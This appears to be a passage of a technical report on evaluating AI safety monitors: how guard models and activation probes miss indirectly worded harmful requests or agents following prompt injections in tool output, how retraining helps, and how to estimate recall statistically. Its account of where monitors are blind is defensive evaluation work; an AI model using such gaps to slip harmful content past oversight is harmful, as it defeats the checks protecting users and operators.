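Real monitors can also rank differently by AUROC than by recall at a fixed FPR. On Karne's indirectly worded requests, an activation probe had an AUROC of 0.92, higher than the 0.86 of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's policy-reading guard. But at an FPR of 1%, the probe flagged 45% of the requests and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 59%.

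Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found that activation-based monitors for AI agents can have a high AUROC and still miss many positive cases. One monitor that combined activations with visible text had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of positive cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. A probe tested on whether an agent would follow instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed them.

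Part of the reason is that Gao computed this AUROC over single attempts but set the alarm budget per case, and each case had ten attempts. If each harmless attempt had an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm, about 40% of harmless cases would raise at least one. Keeping the rate per case at 5% requires a much stricter threshold. The result also rests on fewer positive cases than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance, so the zero is a reason for concern but not a good estimate of the probe's recall.

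### Category, severity and consequence

Even at a fixed FPR, an average over all harmful cases mostly reflects the common ones. Suppose the service's 100 harmful messages break down like this:

| Harm | Messages | Caught | Recall | Severity weight per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 80 | 76 | 95% | 1 |
| Fraud | 15 | 12 | 80% | 5 |
| Biological weapons | 5 | 0 | 0% | 100 |

Average recall is 88%, although the monitor misses every message about biological weapons. Severity-weighted recall gives each case a weight *v* according to how bad a miss would be:

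$$R_v=\frac{\sum_i v_i f_i}{\sum_i v_i},$$

where *f* is 1 if the monitor flags case *i* and 0 if it doesn't. With the weights in the table, it is 136 out of 655, or 21%.

That figure depends heavily on weights someone had to make up. If a biological-weapons message counted for 1,000 instead of 100, the result would be below 3%. The figure is also sensitive to single messages, since catching one more of those five would raise it from 21% to 36%. Severity weighting can help an operator choose between two monitors if the weights are agreed before the test. Recall by category is more informative for describing a single monitor, because readers can apply their own priorities.

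Recall also differs widely between categories in practice. In the study by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, every model missed most of the harmful-advice cases.

Severity still doesn't say whether a miss leads to harm. A monitor that checks requests usually protects a model that refuses many of them by itself, and if the model refuses, a missed request produces nothing dangerous. Setting *v* to 1 for requests the model answers and 0 for those it refuses gives recall on the cases where a miss lets something through. If the model answers a share *q* of harmful requests, average recall is

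$$R=q\,R_{\text{answered}}+(1-q)\,R_{\text{refused}}.$$

When *q* is small, the answered requests hardly affect the average. The model in Karne's main experiment answered 12 of the 647 bluntly worded requests. A monitor that caught every refused request and missed all 12 answered ones would have a recall of 98.1%, but it would block no request that the model hadn't already refused.

### Recall on requests the model would answer

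Karne took the 647 requests from three public benchmarks and had an LLM write each one at three levels of explicitness (indirect, direct and blunt), keeping the original text for the level it already fitted. Two LLM judges checked that every rewrite kept the purpose of the request, and two people who checked a sample of 100 agreed in 97% and 100% of cases.

The model to be protected was Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google. Karne sampled eight replies to each version and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 340 requests at the indirect level, 71 at the direct level and 12 at the blunt level. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a less explicit form. For 86% of these, two automated graders both judged at least one answer harmful when they compared it with the original request.

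Karne then set the threshold of each of seven monitors so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chatbot conversations, and kept that threshold for all three levels. Four of the monitors were text guards and two were activation probes. The last, Latent Guard, compares the model's internal state on a request with its average states on harmful and harmless prompts. The last column below shows how many of the 344 requests each monitor let through in a form that Gemma answered.

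| Monitor | Indirect: recall on refused | Indirect: recall on answered | Direct: recall on refused | Direct: recall on answered | Let through (of 344) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 83% | 35% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 91% | 69% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 89% | 73% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 78% | 39% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 84% | 35% | 270 |
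| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 97% | 68% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 78% | 28% | 261 |

At every level, every monitor caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones. The same held for the blunt versions, where recall on answered requests ranged from 17% for Latent Guard to 75% for three of the others, but those figures are very uncertain because there were only 12 such requests. The results for gpt-oss-safeguard are noisier than the rest because its scores bunch so close to 1 that numerical noise determined some verdicts. Since 17% to 25% of them changed between runs, Karne used the majority verdict from three runs.

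The monitors may have had higher recall on the requests Gemma refused because those requests were more severe than the ones it answered. Karne checked this by splitting the indirect requests into eight kinds of harm. Pooled over the four text guards, recall was higher on refused requests in all eight, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. Severity could still vary within a category, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

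Loosening the threshold narrows the gap in recall between refused and answered requests. When 10% of harmless prompts were flagged, the text guards still caught refused requests 1.7 times as often as answered ones on average. Strict thresholds matter more for rare harms. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, even the best monitor missed 298 of the 344 requests, and Qwen3Guard missed all of them.

This probably happens because both the monitors and the model treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne tested this by changing Qwen3Guard's internal states without changing the text. Adding the average difference between its internal states for blunt and indirect versions of a request raised the share of answered requests it flagged from 26% to 100%. Adding a difference computed only from harmless prompts raised that share to 96%. This was one intervention on one guard, so it supports the explanation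 but doesn't prove it.

Karne did not test distilled students. But Llama Guard 3 labels most indirectly worded harmful requests as safe, so a student trained on its labels would probably miss them too. Measuring how often the student agrees with Llama Guard 3 would not reveal these errors.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, approached the question from the other side by treating the model's refusal as a detector in its own right. They set each monitor to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then compared how many harmful prompts each caught. If the model refuses a share *r* of harmful prompts, the monitor's advantage over it is

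$$\Delta=(1-r)\,R_{\text{answered}}-r\,(1-R_{\text{refused}}).$$

Compared with the model's own refusals, the monitor gains when it catches harmful requests the model answers and loses when it misses requests the model refuses. Across 15 models, Mishra and colleagues found that probes reading the internal state just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while refusals caught 32%. But they identified refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, so part of the gain came from replies that hedged or refused in other words and were counted as answers. Any measurement of recall on answered requests has the same problem, so the rule for what counts as an answer needs checking too. Karne's LLM judge made the opposite mistake and labeled some replies evasive that human annotators considered compliant.

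### Stacking and retraining

Operators often run two monitors, hoping one will catch what the other misses. In Karne's test this added very little. When either of two monitors could flag a request and each kept its own 1% threshold, the best pair reduced the number of requests let through from 153 to 108. But that pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116 when allowed to flag the same share. When pairs were limited to flagging 1% of harmless prompts in total, none did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Averaging two monitors' scores helped for one of the 21 possible pairs, which let through 133. All seven monitors together let through 184.

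Most pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Adding a monitor that misses the same harmful requests as an existing one uses up false-positive budget without adding much recall.

Retraining worked much better. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma answered 105 of those 197 in their indirect form. Karne reset the threshold after each round of training to flag 1% of the same 10,000 harmless prompts. This kept the overall false positive rate fixed, so the added false positives appear in particular kinds of harmless text.

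| Training data | Recall on answered requests | FPR, ordinary prompts | FPR, indirect prompts | FPR, harmless prompts with alarming words | Recall on 24 other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98% | 0.7% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
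| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| As above, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a distillation term | 88% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on less explicit harmful requests almost eliminated the misses, but the guard then flagged 16.1% of harmless requests with indirect wording. In the training data, that style had appeared only in harmful examples. Adding harmless requests at all three levels of explicitness cut that rate to 1.1% and kept recall at 89%.

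Fine-tuning also made the guard flag more harmless prompts that contained words associated with harm. The final version halved these false alarms, partly through a limited use of distillation that penalised the new guard when its scores on harmless prompts moved away from the original's. It still flagged 4.8% of such prompts, twelve times the original rate. On a service where many users write about security, medicine or crime fiction, that could mean many false alarms.

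To reduce those false alarms, Karne added 1,350 harmless prompts that look harmful, taken from a public dataset, to the training set of harmful requests in their original wording. This cut recall on answered requests from 42% to 3.5%. The added prompts were mostly worded indirectly, so the guard learned to classify indirect wording as safe.

The improvement in recall also held at a stricter threshold of 0.1% FPR, where the original guard caught none of the answered requests and the final version caught 60%. Repeating the training on Llama Guard 3 raised its recall on answered requests from 5% to 90%, but the retrained model flagged 13.3% of the harmless prompts with alarming words. The test requests came from the same rewriting process as the training requests, though, so the gain from 44% to 52% on the 24 outside test sets is probably a better guide to how the final Qwen3Guard would perform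 on wording it wasn't trained on.

### Whether misses on refused requests matter

Catching a request the model would refuse anyway can still be useful, because operators also use monitors to find dangerous users. Karne's claim that it adds nothing is therefore too strong. According to OpenAI's July 2025 system card *ChatGPT Agent* (a system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model), the company scans conversations to find and ban people trying to create a biological threat. It expects such a person to need weeks or months of persistent probing. Many of those attempts will end in refusals, and each attempt is evidence about the user.

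However, a monitor doesn't need high recall on every message to find users who repeatedly make harmful requests. If it catches 26% of refused requests, as Llama Guard 3 did at the indirect level, it has a 95% chance of flagging at least one of ten independent attempts. A real user's attempts tend to resemble one another, so the true chance would be lower. False alarms also accumulate. At a 1% FPR, a harmless user who sends ten messages has almost a 10% chance of being flagged. The operator already has the model's refusals as evidence, so the monitor adds less here than its recall on refused requests suggests.

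A better reason to care about refused requests is that a different model might answer them. Karne repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests, compared with Gemma's 340. The guards gave exactly the same scores, but more of their misses now led to an answer. Even the same model might answer a request on the ninth try after refusing it eight times.

The objection justifies reporting recall on refused requests separately, but not averaging it with recall on answered requests. The average depends on how often one particular model refuses, and a high average can hide a monitor that fails whenever the model does. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains the model's refusals on biological topics separately from its classifiers so that their failures will be less correlated. Karne's results suggest that separate training may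 not be enough. The four text guards came from four developers, none of them Google, and they still tended to miss the requests that Google's model answered.

### OpenAI's 98.7%

In April 2025 OpenAI reported in the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models that a new monitor for biological and chemical risk had a recall of 98.7% (OpenAI, 2025). It measured this on 309 conversations, a much narrower set than all the dangerous requests the system could receive. Testers playing the part of attackers had spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous biological help and flagged these conversations as unsafe. OpenAI then simulated its blocking rules on them, and the monitor missed four.

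Testers had judged these conversations unsafe, so the set is closer to cases where a miss leads to harm than a list of harmful prompts would be. But it leaves out dangerous conversations that the testers didn't recognise or didn't think to try.

The card also gives no false-positive rate for the monitor. A monitor that blocked every conversation would have a recall of 100%, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 98.7% comes from good detection and how much from a low threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that the simulation did not include attackers who change tactics after being blocked. If each of 50 attempts had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 48%. OpenAI relies on human monitoring to catch people who keep trying.

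The monitor was a reasoning model, which works through a case before classifying it, so its recall is not evidence of the recall a small distilled classifier could achieve.

Three months later, the ChatGPT Agent card reported a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% for a reasoning monitor. OpenAI had built the new test set from hard cases, and experts had labelled every example. The set included successful attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and examples on the border between high-risk and low-risk biology. Any monitor would be expected to do worse on such a set, so these results don't mean the monitoring had become worse.

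The same card describes a fast classifier that screens all traffic and sends anything related to biology to the reasoning monitor. This is the component most like a distilled student. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold for at least 95% recall and measured 96.0% recall and 73.7% precision on data meant to resemble real traffic. But the labels were synthetic and marked whether a message was about biology, not whether it was dangerous. If a model produced them, the 96.0% measures agreement with that model rather than true recall.

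Converting the precision into an FPR also requires knowing what share of the traffic is about biology. The FPR would be about 0.35% if that share were 1%, and about 1.8% if it were 5%. Multiplying the two recalls to estimate the whole system's recall would be wrong, because they come from different sets and measure different things.

OpenAI changed the test set again for the GPT-6 Astra card, published in September 2026. The new set combined borderline and plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations found by the company's investigators and synthetic examples of behaviour that the company had not seen in real use. OpenAI evaluated the screening stage and the reasoning monitor as one system, which is closer to what users encounter, but the results can't be compared with either the 98.7% or the 83.8% because the test set is different. The card also reports the safety of the model's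 own replies on biology by severity. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe prompts and 97.0% of dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and dangerous applications.

The card also includes a test of both harmful and harmless requests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures cover the model and its monitors together. Some of the higher recall may have come from refusing more often overall, and comparing the two systems at the same false-positive rate would show how much.

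## Estimating recall from few positives and faulty labels

Any recall figure depends on how many harmful cases the tester had and on whether the labels were right. With few harmful cases, chance alone can move the result by tens of percentage points.

### Confidence bounds for recall

Suppose a monitor catches all 59 of the harmful messages in a test. If its true recall is *R* and the cases are independent, the chance of that happening is *R*⁵⁹, which is 4.8% when *R* is 95% and smaller when *R* is lower. The tester can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that recall is at least 95%. More generally, a perfect score on *n* cases supports a recall of at least

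$$0.05^{1/n}\approx 1-\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Catching 10 out of 10 cases supports a claim of only 74% recall, and claiming 99% requires catching 299 out of 299. One miss raises the number of cases needed to claim 95% recall from 59 to 93.

For a monitor that misses some cases, testers often use the Wilson interval. If the monitor catches a share *R̂* of *n* cases, the 95% interval is

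$$\frac{\hat R+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat R(1-\hat R)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

Catching 80 out of 100 positives gives an interval for recall from 71% to 87%. OpenAI's 98.7%, from 305 of 309 conversations, gives an interval from 96.7% to 99.5%. Small categories are much less informative. The monitor in the earlier example missed all five messages about biological weapons, but a monitor with a true recall of 45% would miss all five one time in twenty.

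These bounds account only for sampling error. They assume that the cases are independent and resemble the harms the tester cares about. If the 59 messages are rewordings of ten original requests, they may provide little more information than ten independent cases. Because recall can depend heavily on wording, as it did for Llama Guard 3, even a narrow interval for one kind of wording can't be used to estimate recall on another.

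To learn about the harms that users actually send, the tester needs cases from live traffic. On the service with 10 million messages a day, 100 of them harmful, it would take about 10 million random labels to find 100 harms. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the general formula. If the tester labels *N* random messages and the base rate is π, the variance of the estimated recall is approximately

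$$\frac{R(1-R)}{N\pi}.$$

If a fraction π of messages are harmful, a random sample of *N* labelled messages contains only about *N*π harmful ones, and only those can be used to estimate recall. If true recall is 80%, a standard error of five percentage points requires 64 harmful cases, or about 6.4 million labels when one message in 100,000 is harmful.

### Checking only the flagged messages

Operators already review flagged messages, and those reviews give the monitor's precision. Recall also depends on the harmful messages the monitor let through, and none of those are in the review queue. Estimating recall from the reviewed messages alone produces an error that medical statisticians call verification bias.

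On the example service, reviewers read all 10,080 flagged messages and find 80 harmful ones. Suppose they also check 10,000 random unflagged messages and find none harmful. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of unflagged messages could be harmful, or about 3,000 of the 10 million. The monitor would then have caught 80 of 3,080 harmful messages, a recall of 2.6%, though the sample is also consistent with a recall of 100%.

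This is a very weak test. A sample of 10,000 will contain no missed harmful messages 98% of the time if the monitor has missed 20, and about 14% of the time even if it has missed 2,000. To show that recall is at least 50%, the reviewers would need to check about 375,000 unflagged messages and find no harmful ones.

Estimated recall also depends on how the labels are combined. Reviewers checked one in every 999 unflagged messages, so if one of the 10,000 they checked turned out to be harmful, it would count as 999 missed messages. Estimated recall would then be 80 out of 1,079, or 7.4%. Pooling the labelled messages without this weighting would give 80 out of 81, or 98.8%.

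Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, show how many toxic comments an audit of flagged content can miss. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation, which they argue should mean precision and recall. They ran a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million news comments, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, and 58% of the comments it removed were toxic, but it removed only a third of all the toxic comments.

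### Stratified sampling by score

Unflagged messages are not all equally suspicious. A message just below the threshold is usually more likely to be harmful than one near zero, so a tester can get more from each label by checking more of the high scorers. In stratified sampling, the tester sorts the unflagged messages into groups, or strata, by score and labels a random sample from each. If stratum *h* contains *N_h* messages and a share *p̂_h* of its sample is harmful, the estimated number of missed harms and the estimated recall are

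$$\hat M=\sum_{h=1}^{L}N_h\,\hat p_h,\qquad \hat R=\frac{C}{C+\hat M},$$

where *C* is the number of harmful messages the monitor caught.

The estimate of *M* is unbiased even if the scores are poor. Within a stratum, every message has the same chance of selection, so the sample's harmful share matches the stratum's on average, and the tester knows each stratum's size exactly. Poor scores mix harmful and harmless messages in the same strata, so the tester needs more labels for the same precision.

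The best number of labels for a stratum is proportional to

$$N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)},$$

which favours large strata and strata where the share of harmful messages is neither very low nor very high. The tester doesn't know *p_h* in advance, so Wei and colleagues label a small pilot sample from each stratum and use it to allocate the rest. They add one imaginary harmful and one imaginary harmless case to each pilot so that a stratum with no harmful cases in its pilot still receives labels.

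In Wei and colleagues' simulation on the news comments, the best version of the method needed about half as many labels as random sampling. They also estimated how many personal attacks moderators had left up on six Reddit forums, and calculated savings of 15% to 42% there. The classifier that sorted the comments had learned from a different forum, so the savings did not depend on a perfect match between its training data and the comments it sorted.

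Those attacks made up between 1.5% and 7% of the visible comments. The 20 messages missed on the example service make up 0.0002% of unflagged traffic, a share thousands of times smaller. A pilot of 50 messages per stratum would almost always contain none of them, so the allocation would be little better than a guess.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each message its own chance of selection instead of sorting messages into groups. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that a single random draw selects message *x*, and *q*(*x*) the chance the tester chooses to give it. Each labelled message then gets a weight *w* = *p*/*q*, and estimated recall is

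$$\hat R=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i\,y_i},$$

where *y* is 1 for a harmful message and *f* is 1 for a flagged one. A message with 100 times the ordinary chance of selection counts for one hundredth as much. On average, the extra selections and the smaller weights cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w\,y]=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,y(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,y(x).$$

The score affects only *q*, which cancels out, so the numerator and denominator are both unbiased. Their ratio can be somewhat off in a small sample, but it approaches the true recall as labels accumulate. This requires *q* to be above zero for every harmful message, because weighting cannot correct for messages that have no chance of selection.

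The ideal *q* depends on how likely each message is to be harmful. For estimating recall, *Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) makes the chance of selection proportional to the square root of that probability, multiplied by 1 − *R* for flagged messages and by *R* for unflagged ones. At 80% recall, an unflagged message should be four times as likely to be selected as a flagged message with the same probability of harm.

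Nobody knows these probabilities at the start, so Poms and colleagues, like Marchant and Rubinstein, label examples in batches and update their estimates after each batch. Poms and colleagues tested image classifiers for categories that made up at most 0.1% of the images. Their method estimated F1 as well as competing methods did, with as little as a tenth of the labels. The labels collected for one classifier also worked fairly well for two similar ones, with at most double the mean squared error. An operator comparing several students may therefore not need a new set of labels for each.

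Marchant and Rubinstein also estimated F1 on seven datasets. One contained pairs of product listings, with about 1,075 non-matches for every pair that described the same item. On that dataset, random sampling had a mean squared error at least ten times that of importance sampling. So did stratified sampling that allocated labels in proportion to stratum size, because nearly all the labels went to the huge strata with no matches. Random sampling was competitive on datasets with more balanced classes.

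Testers can combine the two methods by drawing a weighted sample within each stratum. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, did this on six datasets to estimate classifier error rates. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, where the error rate was 1%, random sampling's mean squared error was nine times theirs. On a small breast-cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores predicted errors poorly, but adding strata made it better than random sampling. On another set of digits, importance sampling alone did better than the combination. They prove that the combination helps only under certain conditions, which a badly mismatched score can violate.

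*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks a given policy. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's enforcement models. A small constant added to the score keeps every item's chance above zero. At the same labelling cost, samples in three policy areas contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

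A simulation tested how strongly the sample should favour high scores, using 10,000 labels and a population in which about 0.5% of items broke the policy. Sampling items in proportion to views times the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, compared with sampling by views alone. Using the fourth power of the score instead made violations a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times wider than with the score itself. The interval widened because a few low-scoring items had enormous weights, so each estimate depended on whether the sample happened to include one.

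Dobi and colleagues also simulated an outdated score that no longer separated the classes well. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but the interval became 27% wider with moderate deterioration and 63% with severe deterioration. This supports the theory that a poor score widens the interval without biasing the estimate, although the simulation used a base rate 500 times that of the example service.

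### Harms with very low scores

All these methods focus on high-scoring messages, so they work best when the harmful messages the monitor misses score just below the threshold. On the example service, suppose 18 of the 20 missed messages are among the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages, and the other two score no differently from ordinary chat. The tester labels all of those 100,000 messages and a random 100,000 of the remaining 9.9 million.

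In 98% of such tests, the second sample contains neither of the two low-scoring harms, and estimated recall is 80 out of 98, or 82%. In the other 2%, it contains one, which stands for 99 messages, and the estimate drops to 41%. The estimated number of misses is correct on average, but slightly too low in almost every test and far too high in a few.

Even though the second sample contained no harmful messages, the confidence bound allows for up to 297 among the low scorers, so the test guarantees a recall of only 20%. If the tester had instead used all 200,000 labels on a random sample of unflagged messages and found no harmful ones, the guarantee would have been 35%. Sampling by score gives a better estimate when most misses have fairly high scores, but it leaves fewer labels for checking whether they do.

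Some methods never check low-scoring items. Poms and colleagues sample only from the highest-scoring images, starting with a few times as many as the classifier marks positive and widening the range in each round. On the example service, the range would cover about 180,000 messages, or 1.8% of the traffic, in the fifth round. They acknowledge that this can leave out missed positives and so introduces some bias, which they accept because the estimate becomes much more stable. This was reasonable for their image classifiers, which gave most true positives high scores, but it is dangerous to assume the same of a safety student that may never have learned to recognise some kind of harm. One simpler method they tested, which labelled only the top scorers, consistently overestimated F1 on a set of 50,000 images.

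A partial safeguard is to draw a fixed share δ of the sample at random, regardless of score. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest this for testers who want to reuse their labels to estimate other measures. It also caps every weight at 1/δ, so if a tenth of the sample is drawn at random, no message counts more than ten times. But a tenth of 100,000 labels is only 10,000 random messages, which is the weak audit described above.

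Using another monitor's score to choose messages may help more. A message that the student scores near zero might get a high score from an activation probe or a keyword list. The gain depends on how much the monitors differ in what they miss, and in Karne's tests most pairs tended to miss the same requests.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The estimates so far assume correct labels. Suppose instead that the person checking 10,000 unflagged messages wrongly marks one harmless message in a thousand as harmful. That produces about ten mistakes, each counted as 999 missed harmful messages, and estimated recall falls below 1% even if the sample contains no harmful messages. Experts can recheck ten messages in a few minutes, which should remove most of these mistakes. To find harmful messages that the first reader marked harmless, they would have to reread the whole sample.

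When a teacher labels all the traffic, there may be too many positives to recheck, and a statistical correction looks attractive. The best-known one takes its name from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let π be the true base rate, *r* the teacher's recall and *f* its false-positive rate. The teacher flags a share *r* of the harmful messages and a share *f* of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is

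$$m=r\pi+f(1-\pi).$$

Solving for π gives

$$\pi=\frac{m-f}{r-f}.$$

For the example teacher, with 90% recall and a 0.1% FPR, *m* is 0.1009%, about a hundred times the true base rate. Subtracting 0.1% and dividing by 0.899 gives the correct rate, 0.001%. But the difference between *m* and *f* is much smaller than either number, so a small error in *f* makes the estimate badly wrong.

| FPR the tester assumes | Corrected number of harmful messages a day |
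|---|---|
| 0.09% | 1,212 |
| 0.10% (correct) | 100 |
| 0.11% | −1,012 |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in *f* would make the estimate either twelve times too high or negative. To keep this source of error within 50 messages a day, the tester would need gold labels for about 190 million harmless messages, or 19 days of traffic. Even an exact value of *f* would not be enough for a daily estimate, because the number of false alarms, if they occur independently, varies by about 100 from day to day, which is as many as there are harmful messages.

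The teacher's recall matters much less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% would change the corrected number from 100 to 112. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide a fixed number of gold labels between estimating the two rates. With the example's figures, its rule gives about 99 harmless cases for every harmful one. Safety test sets usually contain a far larger share of harmful cases.

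At Pinterest, an LLM labels the sampled content, and Dobi and colleagues normally report its results without correction. They apply the Rogan–Gladen formula when the LLM's FPR exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the LLM's disagreement with human reviewers becomes large enough to look like a real trend. In the example, the FPR is 99% of the measured rate. They also estimate the LLM's error rates on a random subset of the same weighted sample, because its mistakes may be more common on popular or risky content.

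Their comparison with human reviewers shows that gold labels can be wrong too. In one policy area, a majority vote of three LLM calls had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points below that of a single trained reviewer, measured against expert labels, so the reviewer must have wrongly marked at least 2.7% of the harmless items as harmful. Experts at Pinterest find that false positives are mostly borderline content, so the rate on ordinary traffic is probably much lower. At a base rate of 0.001%, it would have to be thousands of times lower for false positives to be fewer than the harmful items.

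### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the teacher's labels without estimating its recall and FPR separately. The teacher labels a large set of *n* messages, and people add gold labels to a separate random sample of *m* messages that the teacher has also labelled. The tester measures how far the teacher's labels differ from the gold labels on average and subtracts the difference:

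$$\hat\pi=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}T_i-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(T_j-Y_j).$$

If both sets are random samples of the same traffic, the estimate is unbiased whatever kind of mistakes the teacher makes.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this estimate has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen when the samples are large and the judge is imperfect. They also examine a tuned version that decides how much to rely on the teacher:

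$$\hat\pi_\lambda=\lambda\,\bar T_n-\left(\lambda\,\bar T_m-\bar Y_m\right).$$

Here *T̄_n* is the average of the teacher's labels in the large set. In the smaller set, *T̄_m* is the average of the teacher's labels and *Ȳ_m* is the average of the gold labels. Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary version, and setting it to 0 ignores the teacher. On human votes about which of two chatbots gave the better answer, the tuned version's intervals were roughly a third as wide as Rogan–Gladen's. But people chose each chatbot about half the time, and the true rate in Chen and colleagues' simulations was never below 10%.

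At a base rate of 0.001%, the advantage disappears. Suppose the tester adds gold labels to 100,000 random messages. The sample contains about one harmful message and 100 of the teacher's false alarms. Chance variation in those false alarms gives the ordinary version a standard error of about 1,000 harmful messages a day. The gold labels alone give a standard error of about 100, so adding the teacher's labels makes the estimate ten times less precise. The best value of λ is about 0.009, which reduces the variance by less than 1% compared with using the gold labels alone.

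The teacher is much more useful for choosing which messages to give gold labels. If experts read all 10,090 messages that it flags, they find 90 of the 100 harmful ones. The tester still faces the low-score problem of estimating how many harmful messages are among the other 9,989,910.

The gold sample must also represent the traffic. Suppose half the messages in a curated test set are harmful and the teacher misses a tenth of them. It then undercounts harm in the test set by about five percentage points. Prediction-powered inference would add those five points to the rate measured on live traffic, giving an estimate of about 505,000 harmful messages a day. Rogan–Gladen avoids this error by using the teacher's error rates within each class. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased when the share of positive cases differed between the gold set and the test data, but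 prediction-powered inference did not.

This protection requires the teacher to make mistakes at the same rates in the gold set and in the traffic. A tester who picks harmless prompts because they look dangerous will measure too high an FPR. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8% of the difficult harmless prompts in its distillation study, and applying that rate to traffic on which a teacher flags 0.1% of messages would give a large negative estimate of the number of harms. Weighting each message by the inverse of its chance of entering the gold set can correct prediction-powered inference, but the tester must know those chances, and they are unknown for prompts collected from red-teamers and public benchmarks.

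### A judge that flagged nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared an LLM judge with a full human review of test conversations from a system that takes food and drink orders. In one batch, the judge's pipeline caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found, a recall of 22% (95% interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the automated quality gate flagged none, which gives a Wilson interval for recall with an upper limit of 14%. The team estimates recall at roughly 18% across all batches, but this figure combines batches in which reviewers found different numbers and kinds of problems.

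The Rogan–Gladen formula is useless when the judge never flags anything. In that case *m* is zero and the numerator is −*f*, so the corrected rate is zero or negative however many defects exist. Prediction-powered inference still gives a usable answer because it reduces to the average of the gold labels, but all of the information then comes from the human reviewers.

The judge noticed more than its low recall suggests. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, but the notes had no effect because the gate failed a conversation only if the ordering system crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The low recall therefore mostly reflects how the developers connected the system's parts, and is weak evidence of how well an LLM can recognise harm. An operator who tests a student's scores in isolation could miss the same kind of fault, so it is worth sending known harmful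 messages through the whole live system and checking that someone receives the alert.

Human reviewers in the study also missed defects. Two annotators independently read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One flagged 15 as defective and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but most of their disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat their human labels as a lower limit on the number of defects. If a monitor misses the same defects as the reviewers, its recall measured against their labels can be too high.

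### Errors that teacher and student share

A tester could estimate a student's recall from teacher labels by applying the Rogan–Gladen correction separately to the messages the student flags and the messages it passes. This would estimate how many harms the student caught and how many it missed. The method assumes that the teacher has the same recall and false positive rate in both groups, which is unlikely for a distilled student because it was trained on the teacher's mistakes.

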